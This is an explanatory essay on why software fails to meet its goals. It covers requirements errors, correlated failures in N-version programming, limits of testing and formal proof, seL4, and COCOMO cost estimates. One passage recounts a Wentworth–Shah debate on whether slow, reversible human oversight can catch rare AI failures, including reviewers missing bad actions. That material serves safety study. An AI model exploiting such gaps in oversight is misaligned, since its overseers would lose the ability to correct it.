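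Lutz found that the safety-related errors arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. In Jackson's terms, R or E was often wrong. But these errors were the ones left late in testing. The programmers had probably already caught many of their internal faults, so the original mix may have contained far more slips.

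The mix of faults was different at the telephone company AT&T. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) surveyed the problem reports for one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. Requirements accounted for 4.9% of the reports, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%. Most of the rest concerned the testing itself, repeated an earlier report, or turned out not to be faults. Among just the requirements, design and coding reports, the shares were about 15%, 31% and 54%.

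AT&T was updating an existing system, and only 15% to 20% of the code in a release was new, so its engineers may have had fewer requirements to misunderstand than spacecraft designers. The records also began at the testing stage, because developers sorted out earlier problems informally. About two-thirds of the questionnaires came back, some describing repairs made nine months earlier. Management had insisted on anonymous answers and ruled out checking them, so Perry and Stieg could not tell how accurate the answers were.

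Another 15.9% of the reports came from users who had misunderstood what the system was supposed to do. Perry and Stieg blame these misunderstandings largely on informal and outdated documents. Such reports do not count as defects, but someone had still failed to explain clearly what the program did.

Mistakes in requirements cause anywhere from about a seventh of the errors to most of the dangerous ones, depending on the system and on when the records start. A single figure such as "half" doesn't carry over from an operating system to a spacecraft, and is even less likely to apply to a parks department's software.

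### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*N-version programming* would be a straightforward way to deal with programmers' mistakes if those mistakes were unrelated. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two versions to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Sweden's railways used two versions around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the versions disagreed.

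Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. But if all three fail on the same inputs, voting does not reduce the failure rate.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The specification had been used in an earlier experiment, and the researchers had rewritten it to remove ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted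 a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests.

They then ran every program on a million more tests. For each test a program had to produce 241 results, mostly intermediate steps towards the launch decision. It failed the test if any result differed from that of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average one failed on 0.07% of the tests, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99%. Unlike Panko's spreadsheet developers, most of the students had underestimated how reliable their programs were. But the programs tended to fail on the same tests. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and on some, eight did. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 130 tests. The excess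 was around 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

A typical version of the program failed about 700 times per million tests. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among three would fail only one or two times per million. Knight and Leveson later reported that groups of three actually failed about 40 times per million on average. Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 18, but a safety engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of 25 or more.

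Students who never spoke to each other failed on the same inputs because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had given them trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. One shared fault came from comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This shortcut works in exact mathematics, but the specification required a comparison of limited precision. The cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.00015, so a program could treat different angles as equal.

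Programs sometimes failed together even when their faults were different, because the same difficult input exposed mistakes in separate parts of the code. Similarly, a majority vote among the bankruptcy tools that law students helped to build would have supported a harsher reading of "undue hardship" than the courts use.

#### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that this was not proper N-version programming. They thought the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In one of their own six-version experiments, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

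In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The Los Angeles group had published no failure rates for the six versions and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had never tested them for independence. An earlier experiment by a member of that group had an average failure rate of 27%, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's, although they acknowledged that its test cases might have been chosen for their difficulty. They also explained that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which were only meant to keep unsuitable versions out of the experiment.

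The most useful evidence in the reply comes from a separate NASA project, in which four universities produced 20 versions. One of the critics had taken part, and the development method was close to the one the critics favoured. Its researchers also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Casual student work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though better methods might still reduce it. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been adequate for life-critical software, and claimed only that the programs they tested did not fail independently.

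Their result does not show how often other programs fail together, and for the most critical systems testing cannot settle the question. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. A single test machine would take about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours of operation.

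The cost of writing several versions used to be another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. The extra versions will help only to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

### Whether a higher-level language lowers the rate

A programmer who writes Python instead of assembly code can't put a number in the wrong register, but the finished program doesn't necessarily have fewer defects overall. The largest attempt to compare languages led to a long dispute.

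Baishakhi Ray and colleagues, in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (2014), analysed 729 projects in 17 languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had no list of defects, so they counted fixes by searching the messages that programmers attach to their changes for words such as "bug", "error" and "fix". After allowing for factors such as a project's size and age, they found somewhat fewer fixes than average in projects written in Haskell and Clojure, which encourage the functional style that Backus wanted, and more in those written in C++. The effects were small, and Ray and colleagues warned that something other than the language might be responsible.

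In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Emery Berger and colleagues tried to reproduce the study and found serious problems in its data. The original analysis had identified languages by file extension, so it counted some `.ts` files as TypeScript code when they contained translations of a program's menus into other human languages. Berger's team also checked a sample of the supposed bug fixes by hand and judged that about 36% were not bug fixes.

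A reanalysis of the study by Ray and her colleagues, using corrected data and stricter statistics, reduced the number of languages significantly associated with defects from 11 to four, and the remaining effects were tiny. Ray and two of her co-authors replied that this largely confirmed their conclusion, since they had already called the effects small and advised caution. The two groups disagree more about the quality of the original study than about the size of the effect. Neither found good evidence that the choice among these languages makes a large difference to defects.

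Their results don't rule out that languages make a difference. Nobody assigned languages to the projects at random, and programmers may choose C++ for the jobs that are hardest to get right. All 17 languages are much higher-level than assembly code, so the comparison leaves out the biggest step, from assembly code to a higher-level language.

A defect rate per line can also hide the benefit of a language that needs fewer lines. Suppose a job takes 1,000 lines in C and 200 in Python, with ten defects per thousand lines in both. The C program has ten defects and the Python program has two, but a table of defect rates would show no difference. Even a large reduction of this kind would come mostly from fewer coding slips, and no choice among these languages would have corrected the spacecraft requirements that Lutz found to be wrong.

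### Mistakes that never become reports

A misread goal enters a defect database only if someone notices the result, thinks it is wrong and reports it. Some errors take a long time to be reported. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Robert Glass studied errors in military aircraft software that lasted until the software was in operation, and found that the most common kind was omitted logic, where the programmers had left out something the problem required. Nothing in the existing code looks wrong, so a reader can find the error only by knowing about the situation the code fails to handle.

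A problem that users report may not be counted as a defect. The reports in Glass's study also included changes that users wanted but that were not errors. Whether a report counts as an error depends on the requirements written at the start. If the requirements for a lift never mention passengers who get out early, a complaint about the lift's wasted trips becomes a request for a new feature, and the defect count stays the same even if the developers misunderstood what the building's owner wanted.

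Controlled experiments can also miss errors in the specification. In the anti-missile experiment, a program failed when it disagreed with the gold program, which followed the same specification as the other 27. If the specification had described the wrong kind of threat, all 28 programs could have agreed on every test while launching interceptors at the wrong objects.

The people harmed by a mistake may not be able to recognise it either. If one of the bankruptcy tools never asked a debtor about a student loan, the debtor would have had no reason to report a bug.

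## What testing and proof can check, and what they cannot

Since users report only some of the mistakes in a program, programmers also look for them before release. They can test the program by running it on sample inputs, or use logic to prove that it behaves correctly on every input. Both methods need a definition of correct behavior, and if that definition is wrong, a faulty program can pass either check.

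Easterbrook divides verification and validation into two questions each. For the lift, they come out roughly like this:

| | Question | In the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program satisfy its specification? | Does it switch off the motor when the second-floor sensor turns on? |
| Verification | Would the specification achieve the requirement if the environment assumptions were true? | If the car coasts for 8 inches, does it stop level with the floor? |
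| Validation | Have we found all the relevant requirements? | Should the doors also stay shut while the car is moving? |
| Validation | Have we found and understood all the relevant facts about the environment? | Does the car still coast for 8 inches when the brake is worn? |

The second question is whether Jackson's entailment, E, S ⊢ R, holds. If the statements are precise enough, the answers to the first two questions shouldn't depend on who is checking, and a computer could in principle find them. Easterbrook considers validation subjective by nature, because people can disagree about what is true of the world and what they want from it. This seems a little strong for the worn brake, which an engineer can measure, though no measurement will show that the engineers have thought of every fact that matters.

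### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the parks department wants its soil moisture readings in ascending order, with the driest first. The programmer specifies that the output must be in ascending order. If the output is the list *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the condition is

*y*ᵢ ≤ *y*ⱼ whenever 1 ≤ *i* < *j* ≤ *n*

This program satisfies it:

```python
def sort_readings(readings):
    return []
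```

The program ignores the readings and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so it meets the condition. The program will pass every test of this condition, and a one-line proof can show that it always meets the condition.

The specification also needs to require that the output contain exactly the input's items. A programmer might try to express this by requiring every number in the input to appear in the output, and every number in the output to appear in the input. But then the program could turn 17, 12, 17 into 12, 17 and lose a tree. The condition has to count the copies:

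count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input) for every number *v*

For the input 17, 12, 17, the two conditions give these results:

| Output | Ascending order | Exactly the input's items |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No |
| 12, 17 | Yes | No |
| 17, 12, 17 | No | Yes |
| 12, 17, 17 | Yes | Yes |

Only one output can satisfy both conditions for a given list of numbers, so the specification now fully determines the output. It still sets no limit on how long the program can take. The crew may also have wanted the trees in the order that makes for the shortest drive, and finding that out is part of validation.

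In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gives a similar example about factoring. The specification requires a program to take a number *C* and produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, but given 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The programmer then rules out 1 as a value for *A* or *B*, but a program could satisfy the new specification with −1 and −14.

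### Sixteen years of line breaks

Most programmers know what sorting means, so they would soon notice an empty list. Experts worked on a slightly less familiar problem from 1969 to 1985. Peter Naur published a short description of a program that rearranges text into lines. The program may break a line only at a blank or line break in the text, must fill each line as far as possible, and may not exceed a fixed number of characters per line. Naur supplied a program and a proof that it met these requirements.

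John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in Naur's program, some of them serious. The program would never stop unless the text contained a word too long to fit on a line, which counted as an input error. Naur also did not specify what to do with several blanks in a row. Goodenough and Gerhart were writing about testing, which critics such as Dijkstra dismissed because it can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. They used Naur's program to show that a published proof could miss bugs too.

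They then wrote their own description, about four times as long as Naur's, and revised it again for a later version of their paper. Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist then at Santa Barbara, took it apart in his 1985 article "On Formalism in Specifications". As *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post about the article, recounts, he chose this text because its writers had taken such care over it. He still found plenty of faults, including these:

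- Goodenough and Gerhart defined a line as the characters between two successive line breaks. A text without line breaks therefore contains no lines, so a program could print a whole book unbroken without exceeding the limit on line length.
- They required as many words as possible on each line. If a line holds ten characters, "WHO WHAT WHEN" needs two lines, but "WHAT" fits on either of them.
- They required correct output up to "the point of an error", meaning a word that is too long. This could be the end of the last complete word or the last letter that fits.
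- They required the program to set a variable called Alarm to "true" after an error, but gave no value for it otherwise.

Meyer admitted that readers might find him pedantic. A typist could do the job well from Naur's original few sentences. But he pointed out that a computer is stricter about details than any human referee, and that the same kinds of fault occur in specifications for missile guidance and nuclear reactors.

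Meyer's own version uses sets and relations, and divides the problem into three parts. The program must reduce each run of blanks and line breaks to one character. It must keep every line within the limit, which it does by exchanging blanks for line breaks or the reverse. Among the texts that meet these conditions, it must choose one with the fewest lines. He defines the length of the longest line in a text *s* as

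max { *j* − *i* : 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *j* ≤ length(*s*), and none of the characters from *i* + 1 to *j* is a line break }

If the text is "WHO WHAT", a line break and then "WHEN", the longest stretch without a line break is "WHO WHAT", so *i* is 0, *j* is 8 and the longest line has eight characters.

The notation helped him find the mistake about lines. When he tried to write Goodenough and Gerhart's definition as a formula, he needed the maximum of a set of line lengths. An empty set has no maximum, so he had to check whether this one could be empty, and it is when a text has no line breaks. The set in his own definition always contains zero, from the case *i* = *j*. He then translated his definition back into English: if the limit is ten characters, any eleven consecutive characters must include a line break.

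Meyer recommended keeping both versions, a short English text for understanding and a formal one for the fine points. A reader of the blog post objected that many people would ignore the mathematics and work from the English without noticing its ambiguities. Writing a formula also does not settle what somebody wants. Meyer's version still allows both arrangements of "WHO WHAT WHEN" because he saw no reason to prefer one, so a publisher who did prefer one would have to tell the programmer.

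### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted the warning, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith argues that a proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

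He starts from how people design programs. They first form a *model*, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program deals with. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on a model in which vehicles contain a lot of metal, so they don't detect bicycles. The designers then write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but it cannot show whether the model is right.

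If the designers at Thule had assumed that the sky contained only aircraft and missiles, they could have specified an alarm for certain radar echoes, written a program that raised it, and proved that the program met the specification. The proof would have been valid, but the alarm would still have gone off when the moon rose. Smith therefore thinks computer scientists should drop the word "correctness" and call what they prove *relative consistency*. He says that logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world.

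A simulation has the same weakness if its designers build it from the same model. They could run the warning program against a million simulated skies, but none would contain the moon if the designers had not thought of it.

Smith doesn't think the designers could have solved the problem just by being more careful. He imagines a contract meant to guarantee a satisfactory refrigerator, which might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and a limit on electricity use. The supplier could meet those terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. The terms also rule out good refrigerators, since a customer could put a working toaster inside one and complain that it was too warm. People usually fill in the rest of a contract with common sense, which computers in 1985 lacked.

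Jackson's method partly meets Smith's objection, because it makes facts about the world part of the proof. An engineer at Thule using it would have had to write down something like "Strong echoes come only from aircraft and missiles", and a colleague who read that might have thought of the moon. But the proof would assume the sentence was true. Smith also accepts that trying to prove a program correct is useful, because it forces people to spell out their model and often reveals simple bugs.

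Smith thinks people come to trust programs mostly by seeing them work reliably for a long time where they are meant to be used, with room for some failures. Ladkin, who takes up Smith's argument in *Limiting Program Verification*, likewise notes that some computer failures were so subtle that people learned of them only through experience. Nobody could get this kind of experience with a system designed to fight a nuclear war. Smith saw the same limits in people, who also reason from partial models, and suggested looking for ways to slow the weapons down.

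### What 200,000 lines of proof cover

In 1985, Smith put the limit for proofs of correctness at several hundred lines of code. By 2009, a team in Sydney had proved the correctness of seL4, a *microkernel* with 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly. A microkernel, the small core of an operating system, controls the hardware directly, including which programs may use which parts of memory, so a bug in it can affect everything else on the computer.

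The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave and proved that the C code always follows it. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel will therefore never crash. The team wrote the proof by hand in the language of Isabelle, a program that checked every step. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof has 200,000 lines. It covers 7,500 lines of the C code, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

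*seL4*, an early paper on the proof, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code (which starts the kernel) are correct, so a compiler bug could have turned proved C code into faulty machine code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the machine code does what the C code requires. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which programs may access what.

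With these additions, nobody has to trust the compiler, at least at moderate levels of optimisation. According to the seL4 project's website, there could still be errors in the handwritten assembly code, the boot code, and the code that manages two of the processor's fast internal stores. The developers have reviewed these parts by hand. They still run tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

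Proofs of this kind seem to remove bugs. The seL4 developers quote researchers who used a program called Csmith to search for bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, which comes with a proof of correctness. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and in early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong output code. They had found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert.

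Trustworthy Systems warns that users may expect more of the kernel than the proved properties cover. Suppose an engineer runs a lift's motor controller and its advertising screen on one computer, and mistakenly gives the screen's program permission to change the controller's memory. The kernel would correctly allow such a change. The proof shows that the kernel enforces the permissions it is given, but it doesn't cover whether the engineer chose the right ones.

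The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. The team spent about 12 of these verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest on tools and methods, many of which later projects could reuse. People did all of this work, but by 2026 AI systems could also write machine-checked proofs, so a similar project would probably need much less labour. The saving is hard to estimate from seL4's figures because the team also had to decide what to prove and design a kernel simple enough to verify.

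Proof-writing is unusually safe to hand over to an AI system, because the proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof and would reject one with a mistake in its reasoning. But if the programmer asks for the wrong theorem, the checker will accept a valid proof of it. For example, an AI system could prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, even if that list is always empty.

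### Cases that testing seldom meets

Testing can reveal mistakes in the model that a proof misses, if people test the program in the real world and the troublesome case comes up. Thule's operators found out about the moon because it rises often, but rarer cases may not come up at all. The average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, which gave it about an 87% chance of passing the experiment's 200 acceptance tests. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble real use.

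Wentworth and Shah's argument over AI safety was largely about such cases. Shah proposed that AI systems act slowly and reversibly, and compared this to the ways of shutting down a nuclear power plant. People would start with simple tasks they could check quickly, then let the system work faster as they came to trust it. If this removed 95% of the problems, they could use the system to help design a better one that removed 99%, and so on.

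Wentworth agreed that this would make AI systems somewhat less dangerous, but raised several objections:

- "Slow" means slow enough for a person to double-check, which is expensive, and many jobs need fast or irreversible action. Shah expected a modest cost that would fall as people gained confidence in the system.
- People may watch a bad action happen without stopping it, because they don't understand it in enough detail.
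- Somebody has to translate "reversible" into a specification too.
- If millions or billions of rounds of training haven't taught a system what people want, a handful of later corrections may not add much, although they might be of higher quality.

His main objection was that the repeated improvements might stall. If removing 95% of the problems delivered only 10% of the value, he argued, the resulting product seemed unlikely to help its makers remove 99%. It might help them reach 96%, which would deliver perhaps 15% of the value and help them reach 96.5%. These numbers are only illustrative. Shah replied that this could happen, and that his intuition was that it wouldn't, but he had no good arguments for that intuition.

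In a later exchange, Shah said he was somewhat persuaded that testing and reversibility might not be enough even if translation were the whole problem. But he preferred to think in terms of thresholds. For example, he suggested that a product that fails 0.1% of the time might get 1% of its potential market, while one that fails 0.01% of the time might get half, and one that fails 0.001% of the time nearly all of it. Most of the value still comes only once failures are very rare, but at some point the product is good enough, and in some fields ordinary testing and repair can reach that point.

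Shah and Wentworth drew opposite lessons from the big technology companies. Shah pointed out that they release buggy software, fix problems as they come up and make a lot of money. Wentworth agreed, but said this works because the bugs are rarely serious. He argued that if one bug in a hundred killed somebody, the companies would have been sued out of business years ago.

He preferred the example of Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. By his account, on 1 August 2012 somebody accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. The firm fixed the problem in about 45 minutes, but that was too late to save it as an independent business. Its tests had missed the error because it was in how people installed the software. This one case doesn't show how common such failures are.

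Data on how failures are distributed could help to settle the argument. Imagine two programs that each fail in 1% of runs. Testers run each one 10,000 times, and programmers then repair every fault that appeared:

| | Few common faults | Many rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each one causes a failure | 1 run in 1,000 | 1 run in 1,000,000 |
| Failures in 10,000 test runs | About 100 | About 100 |
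| Different faults found | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Failure rate after repairs | Almost certainly 0 | About 0.99% |

The same amount of testing almost certainly fixes the first program and barely improves the second. Testers could tell the two apart before repairing anything, because each fault in the first program would appear about ten times, while nearly every failure in the second would be new. Researchers could keep the same records for an AI system on tasks where mistakes do little harm. If the failures mostly repeat, and the failure rate on new tasks drops sharply after each round of corrections, Shah's plan looks promising. If new failures keep appearing, that would support Wentworth.

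Researchers would also need to record how much harm each failure does, since a system with only a few rare faults could still be unacceptable if one of them is catastrophic. Shah's plan depends on people noticing mistakes in time. Researchers could test whether reviewers do by planting known errors in a system's proposed actions and counting how many the reviewers catch before the actions become irreversible. The failures Wentworth worried about most are the hardest to study this way, because they are too rare to turn up in testing and too damaging to correct afterwards.

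## What the work costs in labour

Wentworth gave no figures for the labour of translating goals into code, and nobody records it separately. Governments count software developers, researchers ask them how they spend their week, and managers use formulas to predict how many months a program will take. All of these numbers combine translation with other work.

### How many developers there are

The United States had 1,717,800 software developer jobs in 2025, with median pay of $135,980 that May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Multiplying the two gives about $234 billion a year, before pensions, offices and other overheads. The Bureau lists analysing users' needs as a developer's first duty.

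The count leaves out 187,600 testers, whose median pay was $104,300. The Bureau also treats computer programmers and systems analysts as separate occupations, although both do part of the same job. Its pay figures exclude the self-employed, and none of these statistics cover the manager who builds a sales forecast in a spreadsheet.

World totals depend even more on who counts as a developer. The market research firm SlashData estimates in *Global Developer Population* (2025) that there were 48.4 million in the third quarter of 2025. The estimate, which includes amateurs, is based on employment statistics, activity on sites such as GitHub and the firm's own surveys, each of which had more than 10,000 responses. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports that 36.5 million of the roughly 47 million developers SlashData counted at the start of that year were professionals.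 JetBrains, which makes programming tools, puts the number of professionals in 2025 at only 20.8 million in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*. The two firms evidently define "professional" differently.

### A developer's week

Developers spend little of their time writing new code. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities over the last five working days. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the week, coding new features 11% (less than four and a half hours of a 40-hour week), debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. These figures are probably medians, since the eleven smaller activities could hardly fill the other 57%. The developers wanted to spend 20% of their time coding and 15% on design.

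Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security push, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But other surveys also find a low share. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys by the research firm IDC and the software company Atlassian that both put coding at 16%. It also cites a study that put coding above 60% by including related work such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In a field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers spent an average of 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

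Programmers spend much more time understanding programs than editing them. In *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), Xin Xia and colleagues recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours. They estimated that the developers spent about 58% of that time understanding programs, 24% navigating them and 5% editing. The researchers couldn't measure understanding directly, so they inferred it from on-screen activity, but the result fits Naur's view that programmers mainly produce an understanding of the program.

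None of these studies has a category for clarifying requirements. If the oak programmer phoned the parks department to ask what counts as dry soil, the studies would count the call as communication, while time spent thinking about the question with the code open would look like reading.

### An estimate for 100,000 lines

Project planners have a figure for requirements because they have to budget for them. One of the best-known planning formulas is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm developed at the American aerospace company TRW. In 1976 a manager there complained that he had just signed proposals to build software for over $50 million each, and nobody could explain why the price wasn't $30 million or $100 million.

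The version in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) rests on data from 161 projects. Its main formula is

effort = 2.94 × *size*ᵏ × *M*, where *k* = 0.91 + 0.01 × *F*

Effort is in person-months of 152 working hours, and *size* is in thousands of lines of code. *M* is the product of seventeen *effort multipliers* for things like the program's complexity and the staff's ability. *F* is the sum of five *scale factors*, which matter more as a program grows. They measure how unfamiliar the product is, how rigid its requirements are, how many risks remain unresolved, how badly the people involved cooperate, and how immature the organisation's methods are.

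At nominal settings, every multiplier is 1, so *M* is 1. The scale factors are 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68, which add up to 18.97 and make *k* equal to 1.0997. For 100,000 lines, *size* is 100, and 100 to the power of 1.0997 is about 158.3. Multiplying by 2.94 gives about 465 person-months. (The manual's opening example has 587 for a program of the same size, because it simply sets the exponent to 1.15.)

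That is nearly 39 years of work for one person, or about $5.3 million at the median American developer's current pay. Each person produces eleven lines per working day, or one every 42 minutes, and spends most of that time on work other than typing. Because *k* is greater than 1, doubling the size of the program more than doubles the effort, multiplying it by 2.14. The manual attributes the extra effort mainly to communication among more people and to fitting more parts together.

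The 465 person-months leave out an initial phase for working out the scope and a final one for handing over the system. With these, the default total is 18% higher, and the manual divides it roughly as follows:

| Activity | Share of total | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 11% | 60 |
| Design | 19% | 102 |
| Implementation | 27% | 149 |
| Assessment, including tests and reviews | 20% | 112 |
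| Management | 11% | 60 |
| Development tools and version control | 6% | 33 |
| Deployment | 6% | 33 |
| Total | 100% | 549 |

These are defaults for drafting a plan, and the manual warns managers not to use them as a substitute for thought. The effort multipliers also suggest that ability matters more in analysts, who work on requirements and design, than in programmers. The lowest rating increases the effort by 42% for analysts and by 34% for programmers.

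#### How well the formula predicts

The formula's estimates were within 30% of the actual effort for about three-quarters of the 161 projects. That is a generous test, because Boehm's group had used the same projects to choose the formula's constants.

Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, compared COCOMO II with newer methods on four sets of past projects, three of which were not used to build COCOMO II. They compared each method's error with that of a crude guess, which assumes that a project will take as long as another one picked at random. COCOMO II's median error was about 13% of the crude guess's error on one set of projects and 15% on another. On the most recent set, 17 NASA projects up to 2010, it was between 34% and 38%, with a wide spread.

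None of the newer methods did clearly better. Boehm was one of the researchers, so he had a stake in that result, but most of the data is public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

In these tests the formula used the recorded size of each program, but a manager planning a project has to guess how many lines it will need. If the guess is half the true figure, the formula's estimate of labour will be less than half of what it should be, however good the constants are. To make that guess, the manager already needs a fair idea of what the program has to do.

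### What higher-level languages saved

*Function points* measure the size of a program by what it does for its users, so analysts can use them to compare languages that need different numbers of lines for the same job. An analyst counts the inputs, outputs, enquiries and files, and weights each by its complexity. The oak-watering program might score five for a simple file of tree records that another system maintains and four for a simple list as output, a total of nine whatever number the programmer chose for "dry".

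The COCOMO II manual lists typical numbers of lines per function point, taken from work by Capers Jones. By these figures, a program with 100,000 lines of C has about 781 function points. The next table shows how long the same program would be in other languages and what COCOMO II predicts for each length at nominal settings.

| Language | Lines per function point | Lines for the same program | Person-months |
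|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 320 | 250,000 | 1,275 |
| C | 128 | 100,000 | 465 |
| Java | 53 | 41,000 | 176 |
| Perl | 27 | 21,000 | 84 |

Moving from assembly to C saves nearly two-thirds of the effort, and moving to Perl, a language of the same general kind as Python, saves more than nine-tenths. But this calculation assumes that a line takes equally long to produce in any language. It also reduces the time for requirements by the same proportion, though the parks department will take just as long to decide what "young" means whichever language the programmer uses.

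Lutz Prechelt, then at the University of Karlsruhe, checked the first assumption in *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000). He compared 80 programs written for the same task, turning telephone numbers into words. Each digit stands for certain letters, and the program has to find every way to spell a number with words from a dictionary of 73,113. For 3586-75, the answers include "Dali um". Where no word fits, the program may leave a single digit in place, as in "Sao 6 um".

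The programmers who used Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl took a median of 3.1 hours to design, write and test the program, compared with 10.0 hours for those who used C, C++ or Java. The C, C++ and Java programs were typically two to three times as long, but programmers wrote roughly the same number of lines per hour in all the languages.

The comparison was flawed because its two groups of programmers worked under different conditions. Master's students wrote the C, C++ and Java programs under supervision, which gave reliable times. Volunteers who answered a call on the internet wrote the others and reported their own hours, and some had read the task days before they started. Prechelt concluded that the true advantage was about a factor of two.

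He also fed the programs some "telephone numbers" made up only of dashes and slashes. The correct result was empty, but he remarks that people don't usually think of such inputs when they read the requirements. About 30 of the 80 programs crashed or gave a wrong answer. They included programs in all seven languages, so a shorter program didn't guarantee that its writer had thought of the case.

Everyone in the study started with a complete written description of their task, so the time savings don't show how long it takes to decide what a program should do.

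### Brooks's limit

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" that deciding what a program should do would limit how much labour any tool could save. He divided the work of building software into *essential* and *accidental* tasks. The essential tasks are to devise the concepts that make up the program: its data, its rules and how they fit together. The accidental tasks are to express those concepts in a programming language and make them run on a real machine.

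Brooks thought the hardest part was "deciding precisely what to build", and that mistakes in it did the most damage and were the hardest to fix later. Customers usually don't know exactly what they want, he wrote, and can't know until they have tried some version of it. He estimated that high-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold, but only by removing accidental work. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

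His argument comes down to simple arithmetic. If a tool eliminates a share *a* of the work, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

A tool has to eliminate nine-tenths of the work to make programming ten times faster. Brooks doubted that accidental work still made up that much of it.

COCOMO II's default shares show how strict this limit is. If a tool did all of the implementation, which is 27% of the total, the project would go only 1.4 times faster. If it also did all of the design and assessment, the project would go about three times faster. The drop from 10.0 hours to 3.1 in Prechelt's result is a 69% saving, but it would shorten the whole project by about 19% if it applied only to implementation, and by 46% if it also applied to design and assessment.

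David Harel, who co-wrote *The Quest for Runware*, replied in 1992 with "Biting the Silver Bullet". He thought Brooks was too pessimistic because he considered inventions one at a time and over only ten years. Harel imagined somebody writing the same essay in 1952. That writer could have dismissed each coming invention as no silver bullet, yet after forty years their combined effect was enormous.

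Harel also thought tools could help with the essential part. He had invented *statecharts*, diagrams that show the states a system can be in and what moves it from one to another, and co-founded a company that sold software for running them. A customer watching a statechart of a lift run on screen could see the doors open while the car was still moving, and object before anyone had written the final program. That would have helped the customers Brooks described who can't say what they want until they see it.

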